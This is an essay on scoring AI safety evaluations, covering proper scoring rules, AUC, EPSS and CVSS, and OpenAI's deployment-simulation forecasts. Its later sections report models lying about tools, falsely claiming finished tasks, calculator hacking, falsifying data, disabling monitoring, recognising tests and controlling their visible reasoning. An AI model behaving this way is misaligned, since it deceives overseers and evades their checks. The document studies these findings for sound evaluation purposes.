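The first two rows measure losses in units of one false alarm. If a miss is as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 50%. Someone relying on T then flags nothing and misses all 10 harmful models, while someone relying on U flags five models, with one false alarm and six misses. If a miss is 24 times as bad, the threshold is 4%. T's user then flags 20 models, with 12 false alarms and two misses, but U's user has to flag all 100.

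T is the better guide when a miss is between 2.75 and 39 times as bad as a false alarm. U is better when a miss is between a quarter and 2.75 times as bad, and outside those ranges they are equally good. Neither evaluation is better in every case, yet U has the better Brier score and T has the better log score, so each score must contain some assumption about how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm.

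### A proper score as an average over costs

The statistician Mark Schervish identified that assumption in 1989. Flores and colleagues trace the idea to 1966, when Shuford and two co-authors wrote proper scoring rules as integrals. Schervish recognised such an integral as an average of the losses from many yes-or-no decisions, each with its own cost ratio. In this form, a proper scoring rule is

score = ∫ loss(c) w(c) dc, integrating from 0 to 1

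Here loss(c) is the loss to someone with cost ratio c who flags every case with a stated probability above c. A false alarm counts as a loss of c and a miss as a loss of 1 − c. The nonnegative weight w(c) determines how much each cost ratio counts.

For the Brier score, the weight is 2 at every c. Suppose an evaluator states a probability of q and there is an incident. Everyone whose c is above q would have missed it, at a cost of 1 − c each, so the penalty is

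2 ∫ (1 − c) dc from q to 1 = (1 − q)²

If there is no incident, everyone whose c is below q would have had a false alarm, and the penalty is

2 ∫ c dc from 0 to q = q²

These are the two Brier penalties. (Flores and colleagues leave out the 2 when they state the result, but the proof in their appendix includes it. It changes only the scale.)

For the log score, the weight is 1/[c(1 − c)]. This cancels one factor in each integral:

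∫ (1/c) dc from q to 1 = −ln q

∫ [1/(1 − c)] dc from 0 to q = −ln(1 − q)

The log score's weight is 6.5 times as large at c = .04 as at c = .5, and about 250 times as large at c = .001. It gives equal weight to ranges that span the same multiple, so the possibility that a miss is 10 to 100 times as bad as a false alarm counts as much as the possibility that it is 100 to 1,000 times as bad. Under the Brier score, the first possibility counts about nine times as much as the second. T does better than U when misses are much worse than false alarms, and the log score gives those cases enough weight to put T ahead.

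Schervish's result also connects two of the yardsticks. Counting the harm from mistakes at one danger threshold is the same calculation as scoring the probabilities, but with all the weight on a single c. Plain accuracy is the special case where c is one half. Choosing between the two yardsticks therefore means choosing how widely to spread the weight, and that should depend on how much the person judging the evaluation knows about the harm each kind of mistake would do.

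### Leaving out costs that nobody has

The log score gives as much extra weight to c near 1 as to c near 0, so half of the extra weight goes to the preferences of people who would rather miss a thousand dangerous models than flag a harmless one. In 2017, Assel and colleagues objected similarly to the Brier score in medicine, arguing that it averages over cost ratios no clinician would consider plausible.

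Flores and colleagues accept the objection and average only over a plausible range, from a to b. They raise any stated probability below a to a, lower any above b to b, and calculate the Brier score as usual. They then subtract the score that perfect foresight would get after the same adjustment and divide the difference by 2(b − a), which gives the average loss over the range. They also give a version of the log score that works in the same way.

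Suppose everyone agrees that a miss is between 9 and 99 times as bad as a false alarm, so that c lies between .01 and .10. If losses are scaled so that one miss and one false alarm add up to 1, T's average loss over this range is 2.45 per 100 models and U's is 4.23. T does clearly better here, although U had the better Brier score over the full range.

R's result also depends on the range of thresholds. Over the full range, its Brier score is nearly four times that of a forecaster who gave every model a one-in-six chance. Between .01 and .10 the two tie, because anyone with a threshold that low would flag all six models with either forecast. R's very high probabilities worsen its score only at higher thresholds, which these users would never set.

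The choice of range also changed which model scored best in Flores and colleagues' breast cancer data. Guidelines recommend tamoxifen, a preventive drug, to women whose risk is above a threshold, which is 1.66%, 2% or 3% depending on the guideline. One of the four risk models, which the researchers had tuned around the 2% threshold, had the worst log score overall (0.193, compared with 0.155 or 0.156 for the others) but the best between 1.66% and 3% (0.0123, compared with 0.0153).

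The disadvantage of a restricted score is that it is proper but not strictly proper. If the range stops at 10%, an evaluator who believes a model has a 30% chance of an incident can say 90% without penalty. This does no harm to people whose decision thresholds lie within the range. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) points out that a forecast can support good decisions at one threshold as long as it puts each case on the correct side. But someone who later uses the 90% for another purpose will be misled, so an evaluator should publish the range along with the score.

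Choosing the range means deciding which thresholds are too low, because the burden of precautions would outweigh their benefit, and which are too high, because nobody would wait to be that sure before acting. For catastrophic harms the range will be wide, since people may disagree about whether a miss is a hundred or a million times as bad as a false alarm. The restricted log score suits this disagreement better than the restricted Brier score, which gives nearly all the weight to the mildest view.

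### The costs hidden in AUC

AUC depends only on the order of the models, so it may seem to avoid the question of costs. The statistician David Hand argued in 2009 that it doesn't. When the stated probabilities are calibrated, Flores and colleagues write Hand's result as

AUC = 1 − (average loss) / [2π(1 − π)]

where π is the base rate. To get the average loss, one sets the threshold at each of the evaluation's own stated probabilities in turn.

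Of T's 100 stated probabilities, 80 are 2.5% and 20 are 40%. T's loss per model is 0.0225 at a threshold of 2.5% and 0.06 at 40%. Weighting these losses by 80% and 20% gives an average of 0.03, and so an AUC of 1 − 0.03/0.18, or 0.83. T's AUC therefore puts 80% of its weight on a miss being 39 times as bad as a false alarm and 20% on its being 1.5 times as bad. U's AUC puts 95% of its weight on a miss being about 15 times as bad and 5% on its being a quarter as bad.

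Hand objects that how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm shouldn't depend on which evaluation someone is judging. Missing a bioweapon risk is as bad when U does it as when T does. Hand proposed the H measure instead, which weights the possible levels of relative severity the same way for every evaluation and assumes that people always find the best threshold. The weight is proportional to c(1 − c), so it is largest where the two mistakes are equally bad. This is roughly the opposite of the log score's weighting, and the H measure would rank U above T. A fixed weighting makes the comparison consistent, but it can still be wrong for rare and severe harms.

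Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2018) defend AUC in *Threshold Choice Methods* by questioning how people set thresholds. Hand's reading and the theory of proper scores both use costs to determine which cases are worth flagging. In practice, someone might always use the same cut-off, or might decide what share of cases to flag and take the highest-ranked ones. Each method gives a different expected loss from the same scores.

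Their example compares two standard kinds of model, naive Bayes and a decision tree, giving equal weight to every cost ratio.

| How the user sets the threshold | Loss, naive Bayes | Loss, decision tree | Matching measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always at 0.5 | 0.510 | 0.375 | Accuracy |
| At the probability that the costs imply | 0.328 | 0.231 | Brier score |
| By the share of cases to flag | 0.188 | 0.248 | AUC |

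The decision tree did better under the first two habits and naive Bayes under the third. Naive Bayes had the better ranking but poor probabilities, so it did best with users who ignored the probabilities, and that combination had the lowest loss in the table. Hernández-Orallo and his colleagues conclude that a model's expected loss is undefined until someone specifies how they will turn its scores into decisions, and that AUC is the right measure for people who decide by share.

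The share of cases they flag makes the defence weaker for dangerous capabilities. In their third row, this share equals the weight given to a miss divided by the combined weight of a miss and a false alarm. If a miss is 24 times as bad as a false alarm, they flag 96% of all cases, however unlikely most of them are to cause harm. This may be reasonable when half of the cases are harmful, but not when one in fifty is.

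Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also show that AUC is the right measure when the share of models to examine is picked at random, and this seems closer to how safety testing works. A team often has the staff to examine a certain number of models, and nobody outside the team knows that number in advance. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues add that proper scores are better when the probabilities are well calibrated. Most dangerous capability evaluations give scores that aren't probabilities, so Hand's objection has less force against ranking them by AUC than it would against ranking S that way.

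### From the decision to the yardstick

Flores and colleagues suggest asking two questions before choosing a measure. The first is whether decisions compete for limited places, so that examining one case can mean not examining another. The second is whether anyone knows the threshold, or the number of places, in advance. The table applies both questions to AI models.

| Decision | What is known in advance | Yardstick |
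|---|---|---|
| One model to inspect | There is one place | How harmful the model named riskiest was, compared with the worst |
| A fixed legal line | The threshold | Misses and false alarms at that line, weighted by cost |
| A limited number of reviews | The number of places | Share of the harmful models found in that many places |
| A limited number of reviews, not yet set | Only that places are limited | AUC, or a rank correlation if harm comes in degrees |
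| Many users with different costs | A plausible range of costs | Brier or log score over that range |

The measure in the first row gives partial credit for naming a model almost as risky as the riskiest one, while marking the top pick only as right or wrong does not.

When the law sets the line, lawmakers had to weigh the consequences of where to draw it, so evaluators don't have to. Evaluators still need to know how their scores relate to the line, which is easier if the law defines it by a test result rather than by a level of risk.

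### Severity and probability in software security

Computer security teams have faced the same choice for years and have far more outcomes to learn from. The CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) list, which has an entry for each publicly known software flaw, had 192,035 entries by the end of 2022, according to *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023). No company can fix every flaw at once. *The EPSS Model*, published by FIRST, an international association of security teams, describes one of the two main systems for deciding what to fix first.

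The older system, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), rates the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10. Its base score combines how an attacker would reach the flaw, how complex the attack is, what privileges and user actions it needs, and how much it would damage the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the system. The base score doesn't change when someone publishes working attack code. Empirical Security's *EPSS* notes that many practitioners expect CVSS to track exploitation, although the CVSS documentation describes it as a measure of technical severity, not risk. The SANS Internet Storm Center points out that a flaw scored 9.8 in obscure software can be less dangerous than one scored 6.5 that ransomware gangs are using.

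The newer system, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), gives the probability that sensors will record an attempt to exploit a flaw within the next 30 days. Security companies supply records of attempted attacks from intrusion detectors and decoy machines. A machine learning model links those attempts to what people knew about each flaw beforehand. Version 3 used 1,477 variables, including the software's vendor, the age of the flaw, published attack code and CVSS ratings.

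Even this forecast had to be changed to suit its users' decisions. The first version predicted exploitation within a year of publication, which users said was of little help because they plan repairs for the next patching cycle. The second version used a 30-day window.

Both systems produce a number that a company can use as a cut-off. Security researchers describe the result with three measures. Effort is the share of all flaws that the cut-off selects for fixing. Coverage, or recall, is the share of exploited flaws that it selects. Efficiency, or precision, is the share of selected flaws that were exploited. The figures below come from Jacobs and colleagues for 2022, FIRST for 2023 and Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* for 2025.

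| Rule | Effort | Coverage | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS 9.1 or more, December 2022 | about 15% | 33.5% | 6.1% |
| EPSS version 3 at the same effort | about 15% | 90.4% | 24.1% |
| CVSS 7 or more, October 2023 | 57.4% | 82.2% | 4.0% |
| EPSS 10% or more, October 2023 | 2.7% | 63.2% | 65.2% |
| CVSS 7 or more, 2025 | 50.7% | 74.6% | about 6% |
| EPSS version 4 at similar coverage | 6% | about 75% | 47% |

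The comparison at equal effort is the fairest for a team with limited staff, and companies typically fix only about 10% to 15% of their open flaws in a month. Within that limit, EPSS caught nearly three times as many of the exploited flaws. For a team that requires a certain level of coverage, EPSS cut the work eightfold in the 2025 comparison.

The October 2023 comparison is harder to interpret because the two rules differ in both effort and coverage. The CVSS rule produced 76,858 false alarms and 686 misses, and the EPSS rule produced 1,300 false alarms and 1,417 misses. By the cost rule, the CVSS cut-off was better for any company that thought a miss more than about 103 times as bad as a needless repair. But those costs imply an EPSS cut-off just below 1%, so such a company shouldn't have been using 10%. Comparing two scores at one cut-off each can therefore make a good score look worse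 than it is because its cut-off was poorly chosen.

For EPSS version 3, the cut-off with the best F1 was 36%, which gave an efficiency of 78.5% and a coverage of 67.8%. Acting on calibrated probabilities at that cut-off means treating a miss as only about 1.8 times as bad as a needless repair, and a company worried about ransomware is unlikely to accept that ratio.

FIRST has never recommended a threshold, because it says the right one depends on how much risk an organisation will tolerate and what resources it has. A company with few staff might fix only flaws with a probability above 50%, for a coverage of about 45% and an efficiency of about 85%, while a more cautious one might lower the threshold to 5% or 1%. This is the case in the last row of the earlier table, many users with different costs, and FIRST handles it by publishing the probabilities and letting each user choose a threshold.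 It also publishes a percentile beside each probability, according to Empirical Security's *EPSS Models*, which helps users who prefer to fix a set share of flaws.

### When a fixed cut-off changes its meaning

A cut-off based on probabilities doesn't stay stable forever. Version 4 of EPSS added evidence from malware, including ransomware, which changed how much work each cut-off required. A company whose policy specified a particular probability then had to fix a different number of flaws under the same policy. A rule such as "fix the top 10%" would have kept the workload constant, but not the level of risk.

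Now that AI models are finding flaws in large numbers, a team that fixes everything above a severity cut-off has much more work, even though the danger has increased little. Epoch AI (2026) counted around 1,550 high- and critical-severity flaws published by notable organisations in June 2026, more than three times the monthly record before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April. But according to APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026), the number of flaws that attackers have exploited, or whose EPSS probability of exploitation is above 10%, has stayed largely flat.

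Version 5 of EPSS came out on 15 June 2026 and covers more than 318,000 flaws. Empirical Security, which produces the scores, tested it with a ranking measure on which random guessing would get about 0.025 and a perfect forecast 1. *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports a rise from 0.514 for version 4 to 0.633 for version 5 on the same data. The company also refined the calibration, which a ranking measure can't show.

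Jacobs and colleagues reported a Brier score of 0.0162 for EPSS version 3 and called it very low. They present it as a measure of calibration, but a Brier score also depends on resolution and the base rate. Attackers tried to exploit almost 8,000 flaws that month, about 4% of the total, so giving every flaw a 4% chance would have scored about 0.040. The EPSS score is roughly 60% lower, which is good but less striking than 0.0162 looks by itself. Their plot of stated probabilities against observed frequencies is better evidence of calibration, and its curve lies close to the ideal line.

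*Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) notes that FIRST doesn't share the data, model or code behind EPSS, and *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2025), from the US standards agency NIST, says that EPSS "has known inaccurate values". The outcome data are also incomplete, because most of the sensors detect only attacks that someone has already described. They also detect attacks over a network better than attacks on medical devices or industrial equipment. EPSS could therefore look accurate on its own records while underestimating attacks that the sensors can't detect.

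### What carries over to AI models

A capability test resembles CVSS more than EPSS, since it measures what could happen if someone used the ability, not how likely that is. Experience with software flaws suggests that such a measure is useful as an input to a forecast but works poorly as a cut-off by itself. Severity still matters, because EPSS doesn't estimate how much damage an attack would do, and a user has to multiply the probability by the harm. Accounting for harm matters even more for AI models, because the worst harms differ from the common ones by far more than a factor of ten.

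Exposure differs between users in both software security and AI. Half of all exploited flaws never show up in more than 0.02% of organisations, according to Cyentia Institute's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild*. A flaw that is very likely to be exploited somewhere may therefore pose almost no risk to a particular hospital. Similarly, the probability that an AI model will have a serious incident somewhere in the world is useful to a regulator but of little use to a single customer.

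EPSS's definition of an outcome is worth copying. It counts recorded attempts to exploit a flaw, even if they fail or the target doesn't have the flaw. If a company repairs a flaw because of a high EPSS score, a failed attack still counts in the forecast's favour. An AI developer that adds safeguards because of a test result and then sees no incident might seem to have acted on a false alarm. Counting the misuse attempts its safeguards blocked would give the evaluation credit for a correct warning, though usually only the developer can count them.

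EPSS's statistical methods carry over much less well to AI models. EPSS learns from around 12,000 exploited flaws every month, and each forecast can be checked after 30 days. Gray Swan's safeguard tests cover 54 models and the Safety Index covers 56, and only a few of those may ever have a serious incident. That would be too little data to fit EPSS's 1,477 variables, or even to draw a useful calibration curve.

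The coverage of 63.2% in October 2023 is based on 3,852 exploited flaws, so its margin of error is about 1.5 percentage points, treating the flaws as independent. If five AI models had serious incidents and an evaluation had flagged three of them, its coverage would be 60%, with a 95% interval from about 15% to 95%. Security teams can test many cut-offs on last year's data and pick the one that suits them. An AI regulator who did that with five incidents would mostly be fitting the cut-off to chance, and would do better to set it before any results come in, based on how bad each kind of error would be.

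Forecasters can get more outcomes by predicting something smaller than a model's whole record. For GPT-5.4, OpenAI's researchers forecast how often each kind of misuse would occur in a million conversations. A system like EPSS is easier to imagine for conversations than for models. It could help a company choose which conversations to review when there are too many to review them all, but it wouldn't settle whether to release the next model.

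## One set of forecasts marked in several ways

Williams and colleagues forecast 20 kinds of misbehaviour by GPT-5.4, which provides a rare chance to try these measures on real outcomes. They also worked out what the same method would have forecast for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had already released. The forecasts did very well on some measures, but on others they did no better than assuming that nothing would change.

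### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Deployment simulation starts with user messages drawn at random from recent ChatGPT conversations. The researchers keep everything up to and including each message and delete the rest. The unreleased model then writes the next reply, and an AI grader checks that reply for each kind of misbehaviour. If the grader marks 25 replies in 100,000 as hateful, the forecast for hate is 25 per 100,000. An automated audit also searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed. After the release, the researchers run the same grader on the new model's real conversations.

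Eleven of the 20 categories cover content that OpenAI forbids, such as harassment, hate, help with crimes, and replies that reinforce a user's delusions. The other nine mostly concern dishonesty, such as making up facts, lying about what a tool returned, falsely claiming to have finished a task, and calculator hacking. One of the nine is how often the model remarks in its reasoning that someone is testing it.

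The study uses about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The conversations come only from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers left out business accounts, coding agents, and conversations with attached files. The results therefore cover one developer's models, mostly in ordinary chat.

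They also measure misbehaviour rather than harm, so a hateful reply counts whether or not it hurts anyone. The same graders produce both the forecast and the outcome. If they usually overlook a kind of misbehaviour, it will look rare in both, and the forecast will seem accurate.

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with two simpler methods. One uses the previous model's rates as its forecast. The other uses Challenging Prompts, OpenAI's existing test of difficult prompts, which covers nine of the forbidden kinds of content.

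### Two registrations and a copying error

The researchers registered their first forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. By then, GPT-5.4 had been in use for weeks.

After seeing the outcomes, the team found two mistakes, both of which had made the simulation look better than it was. One was a programming error in the forecasts from Challenging Prompts. The other was a copying error that put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. Correcting that number alone changed the simulation's average result from slightly better than the no-change forecast to slightly worse.

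The table shows the number of categories in which the simulation had the better log score, based on the results Williams and colleagues give for each stage. The p-value is the chance of an average lead at least this large if neither method were really better.

| Forecasts | Better than no change | p | Better than Challenging Prompts | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March, before release | 11 of 20 | 0.64 | 7 of 9 | 0.13 |
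| April, blind to outcomes | 12 of 20 | 0.20 | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
| Corrected | 11 of 20 | 0.66 | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

The team made the corrections after seeing the outcomes, so Williams and colleagues say the last result should not count as confirmation, even though 0.047 is below the usual 0.05 limit. The only forecasts made before release didn't clearly beat either alternative.

### The verdicts

The next table shows the same forecasts marked in other ways. The direction counts come from the study, and the other rows follow from the rates in its appendix.

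| Yardstick | Simulation | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of change, rate moved at least 1.5-fold | 12 of 13 | Challenging Prompts: 7 of 13 |
| Direction of change, all cases | 20 of 27 | Challenging Prompts: 16 of 27 |
| Model with the highest rate, out of three | 4 of 9, 1 tie | Challenging Prompts: 5 of 9, 1 tie |
| Pairs of models in the right order | 13 of 27, 3 ties | Challenging Prompts: 18 of 27, 3 ties |
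| Correlation of log rates, GPT-5.4 | 0.88 | No change: 0.87 |
| Median error, GPT-5.4 | 1.5-fold | No change: 1.5-fold |
| Largest error, GPT-5.4 | 21-fold | No change: 5-fold |

The simulation did best at predicting whether a kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common when a new model replaced the old one. Three releases and nine categories give 27 cases. The real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 of them, and the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of those.

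The simulation's lead over Challenging Prompts is partly due to one category, extremism. None of the models gave an unsafe answer to the extremism prompts, so Challenging Prompts could not forecast a direction there, and the study counts all three cases as wrong. Without extremism, the simulation is right in 9 of 10 cases and Challenging Prompts in 7. Someone who always predicted an increase would have been right in 8 of the original 13 cases. In the 14 cases where the rate changed less, Challenging Prompts was right in 9 and the simulation in 8.

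Across all three releases and 20 categories, the logarithms of the forecast and real rates have a correlation of 0.91. But the real rates range from under 1 to hundreds per 100,000, so a forecaster can get a high correlation just by knowing that made-up facts are common and extremism is rare. For GPT-5.4, copying the previous model's rates gives a correlation of 0.87, almost the same as the simulation's 0.88. The correlation mainly reflects the order of the categories, so it doesn't show whether an evaluator can rank models.

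On the log score, the comparison with the no-change forecast depends mostly on three categories.

| GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies | Simulation | No change | Real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up facts | 127 | 268 | 322 |
| Lying about tools | 198 | 65 | 207 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 11 | 35 |

The simulation scores worse than the no-change forecast on made-up facts and better on lying about tools. These differences almost cancel out, and calculator hacking accounts for most of the remainder. The Brier score would have favoured the no-change forecast more clearly. On that score, the simulation's penalty beyond that of a perfect forecast is nearly twice the no-change forecast's, mostly because of made-up facts.

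Almost all of the simulation's lead over Challenging Prompts on the log score comes from non-violent crime, sexual content and extremism. These are the three categories in which the line fitted to earlier models failed, so that failure partly explains the lead.

### Drawing a line

The researchers set their own threshold at a rate of about 0.003% and predicted that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misbehaviour at or above it. A kind of misbehaviour that occurs at that rate should appear about 20 times in a sample of 700,000 conversations, and the chance of it appearing fewer than 10 times is under 0.5%. Finding no new kind with 10 or more cases therefore supports the prediction, provided the audit detects any kind that appears 10 times.

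The audit found nothing new. The main evidence that it would have detected a new behaviour comes from a simulated release of GPT-5.1, where it identified calculator hacking, which first appeared with that model. Williams and colleagues call this evidence limited because it rests on one fairly common behaviour. A forecast of "nothing new" is also easy to get right, and would have been correct for two of the three releases, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

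A threshold could also apply to the known categories. Suppose a company wanted a warning about any misbehaviour that would occur more than 100 times in 100,000 replies. Five categories exceeded that rate with GPT-5.4. The simulation would have flagged four of them and the no-change forecast three, with no false alarms from either. Six categories exceeded a threshold of 50. The no-change forecast would have flagged all six, while the simulation would have missed harassment, which it put at 36.5 when the real rate was 63.4. Neither threshold is a more natural choice, so which forecast does better depends on the one the company chose beforehand.

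### Why a good forecast of change can give a bad ranking

A top pick is right if the model with the highest forecast in a category also had the highest real rate. Among GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the simulation's top pick was right for harassment, graphic violence, sexual content and self-harm, and wrong for hate, sexual content involving minors, violent crime and non-violent crime. Its three forecasts for extremism were equal. Random guesses would get at least four of the other eight categories right about a quarter of the time.

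Hate is the clearest failure. The simulation gave GPT-5.2 the highest rate of the three models, but GPT-5.2 turned out to have the lowest.

| Hateful replies per 100,000 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast, from the previous model's conversations | 20.2 | 27.6 | 25.1 |
| Simulation on the model's own conversations | 37.9 | 14.3 | not given |
| Real rate | 38.0 | 17.8 | 39.0 |

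The three forecasts are not directly comparable, because each used conversations from a different period. GPT-5.1 gave nearly twice as many hateful replies in its own users' conversations as in those from GPT-5's time. GPT-5.2 gave about half as many in its own users' conversations as in those from GPT-5.1's time. Users had evidently been steering ChatGPT towards hateful content more often while GPT-5.1 was in use, and this raised the forecast for GPT-5.2.

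The direction forecasts avoid this problem because both models answer the same conversations. One can link them into a ranking by multiplying the simulated change from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 by the change from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4. This puts 19 of the 27 pairs in the right order, compared with 13 for the raw forecasts and 18 for Challenging Prompts, which gives every model the same questions. The simulation's poor ranking therefore comes largely from changes in the conversations, but even the linked ranking has the right model at the top in only five of the nine categories.

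The real rates also depend on the conversations. Williams and colleagues found that, for the typical category, the rate varied more from week to week under a single model than between one model and the next. Some of that variation may come from changes OpenAI made while a model was in use, such as updates to its standing instructions. If two models have similar rates, their ranking could depend on which weeks the measurements cover.

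A forecast can also get the change roughly right and the level wrong. For hate, the simulated rate rose about 75%, from 14.3 with GPT-5.2 to 25.1 with GPT-5.4, while the real rate rose from 17.8 to 39.0. Applying the simulated rise to GPT-5.2's real rate would have given a forecast of 31, closer to the real result than either the simulation or the no-change forecast. Doing the same for all nine kinds of forbidden content covered by Challenging Prompts would have cut the simulation's extra log penalty over a perfect forecast by about two fifths. This calculation uses hindsight and only a few categories, but it suggests using the simulation to estimate the change and the previous model's record to estimate the level.

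The forecast for calculator hacking was wrong for another reason. The researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4, which should produce the same rates as real use, so any gap must come from the replay itself. The largest errors came mainly from such gaps. With a perfect replay, the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was running the model on different software from ChatGPT's, which they have since fixed.

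A company deciding whether to use the method in future might reasonably excuse an engineering mistake of this kind, but one that had already relied on the forecast would have been unprepared for a problem 21 times as common as it expected.

### When the model suspects a test

A forecast will also be wrong if the model behaves differently because it recognises the test. Replaying real conversations should make this less likely. In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts as real use or tests. It classified at least 98.9% of transcripts from each group of ordinary tests as tests, mostly because of obvious clues such as exam-style questions. It classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests.

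A model that can identify a test when asked may not reason about being tested during the test. The researchers therefore also searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning for passages about how someone might be grading or monitoring it. They found such passages in 0.12% of real conversations and in 62% to 76% of tests designed to reveal scheming or cheating. The simulated rate was again close to the rate in real conversations.

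This advantage can't explain why the simulation beat Challenging Prompts on direction, since those prompts also come from real conversations. It would matter more in a comparison with tests that researchers write themselves.

Replaying the work of coding agents is harder than replaying chat. An agent may use its tools hundreds of times in one task, and running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues had another model simulate the tools' responses. They gave it the original conversation, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. A GPT-5.4 judge then compared a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and had to pick the real one. When the simulator had these resources, the judge picked the simulated continuation 49.5% of the time,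 close to the 50% expected from guessing, compared with 11.6% without them.

OpenAI has continued to use the method. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that simulation before release showed GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaving more often than GPT-5.5, though still at a low rate. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks from OpenAI employees. GPT-6 Astra was flagged 34 times for serious misbehaviour, such as disabling monitoring or deleting stored data without asking, and GPT-5.6 Sol was flagged 73 times.

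Awareness of testing is a bigger problem in that comparison. Astra's reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original work, which several models had done. Giving both models the same tasks cancels out errors that affect them equally, but this one may affect Astra more. When OpenAI left out tasks in which either model mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. That is only partly reassuring, because a model can suspect a test without writing it down, and OpenAI also found Astra better than Sol at controlling what its written reasoning contains.

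Apollo Research, an outside testing group, had similar doubts about its tests of Astra. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But at Astra's two highest reasoning settings, 41% and 51% of Apollo's samples included a statement that the model might be in a test. Apollo concluded that such low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

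### Old public chats and a synthetic audit

Outside evaluators can't replay OpenAI's private conversations, so Sheahan and Carroll, who also worked on the main study, tried a public substitute in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (2026). They used WildChat, a collection of conversations that volunteers had with older ChatGPT models in 2023 and 2024. They had five OpenAI models write new final replies to about 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the rates of misbehaviour in the replies with the rates in real use.

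This tests ranking properly because every model answers the same conversations. Each of 18 categories has two rankings of the models, one by their rate on WildChat and one by their real rate. The average rank correlation (Spearman's rho) between the two was 0.57. With five models, swapping the first and third gives a rho of 0.6, so the average WildChat ranking was about that far from the truth. The WildChat ranking is much better than chance, but someone using it to find the worst model would often pick the wrong one.

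The rates estimated from WildChat were also less accurate. Williams and colleagues report an average error of 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold using OpenAI's own recent private conversations. They also used WildChat to predict which of two models would have the lower rate, and were right 63.9% of the time. Results were much worse for the six kinds of misbehaviour most connected to tool use, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. WildChat is mostly short conversations, and about two thirds of the sample had no more than two user messages.

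A second comparison produced a far higher correlation. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and used GPT-5.4 to judge whether each reply was misaligned in any way. Eleven of those models also had published scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates long conversations to draw out dangerous behaviour such as deception or resisting oversight. The two rankings of these 11 models had a rho of 0.973, with 53 of the 55 pairs in the same order.

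Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations and don't know which is right. Behaviour in ordinary chats may reflect a general tendency towards safe behaviour that also holds when the stakes are higher. Or Petri's overall score may depend largely on common faults, such as making things up or refusing badly, which WildChat also picks up. In that case, the agreement would show little about high-stakes behaviour.

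The second explanation seems to me safer to assume, because neither ranking in this comparison records what happened in use. Two tests can agree almost perfectly because they share a blind spot. Release dates may also account for part of the agreement, since newer models tended to do better on both. Sheahan and Carroll compared WildChat with real rates, which is a more relevant check on predicting real use, and the average correlation was only 0.57. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because that comparison involved fewer models, all from one company, and ranked them separately for each fault.

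An OpenAI judge may also favour OpenAI's models. Repeating the test with OpenAI's older o3 model as the judge hardly changed the order, but this doesn't rule out a bias that both judges share. Sheahan and Carroll also had to infer which models the unlabelled points on the Petri chart represented from the models' release dates.

### Behaviour too rare to appear in the sample

OpenAI says its simulations can't be expected to measure anything that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, and presents them as a supplement to adversarial testing, not a replacement. The harms that most evaluations of dangerous capabilities address would usually be rarer than that.

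An earlier method, described by Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tries to forecast such behaviour before it appears. A model's replies vary, so a question that almost always gets a refusal may get a dangerous answer once in a million attempts. They estimate this chance, which they call the elicitation probability, for each test question. They then study how the highest of these probabilities grow as the number of questions increases.

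Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one question in n reaches or exceeds. Statistical theory about extreme values suggests that, for many kinds of data,

−log Q(n) ≈ C × n^(−k)

where C and k are positive constants. In an invented example, the best question in a hundred works once in 100 million attempts, and the best in a thousand works once in 10,000. The number of zeros has halved, from eight to four. If the pattern holds, it halves again with each further tenfold increase, so the best question in 10,000 would work once in 100 attempts and the best in 100,000 once in 10. A company could therefore foresee a dangerous question from tests in which every question had failed.

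Jones and colleagues fit the curve to the 10 most effective questions in a small test and check it against a larger one. Their main experiments were about instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 questions to forecast the most effective of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the questions.

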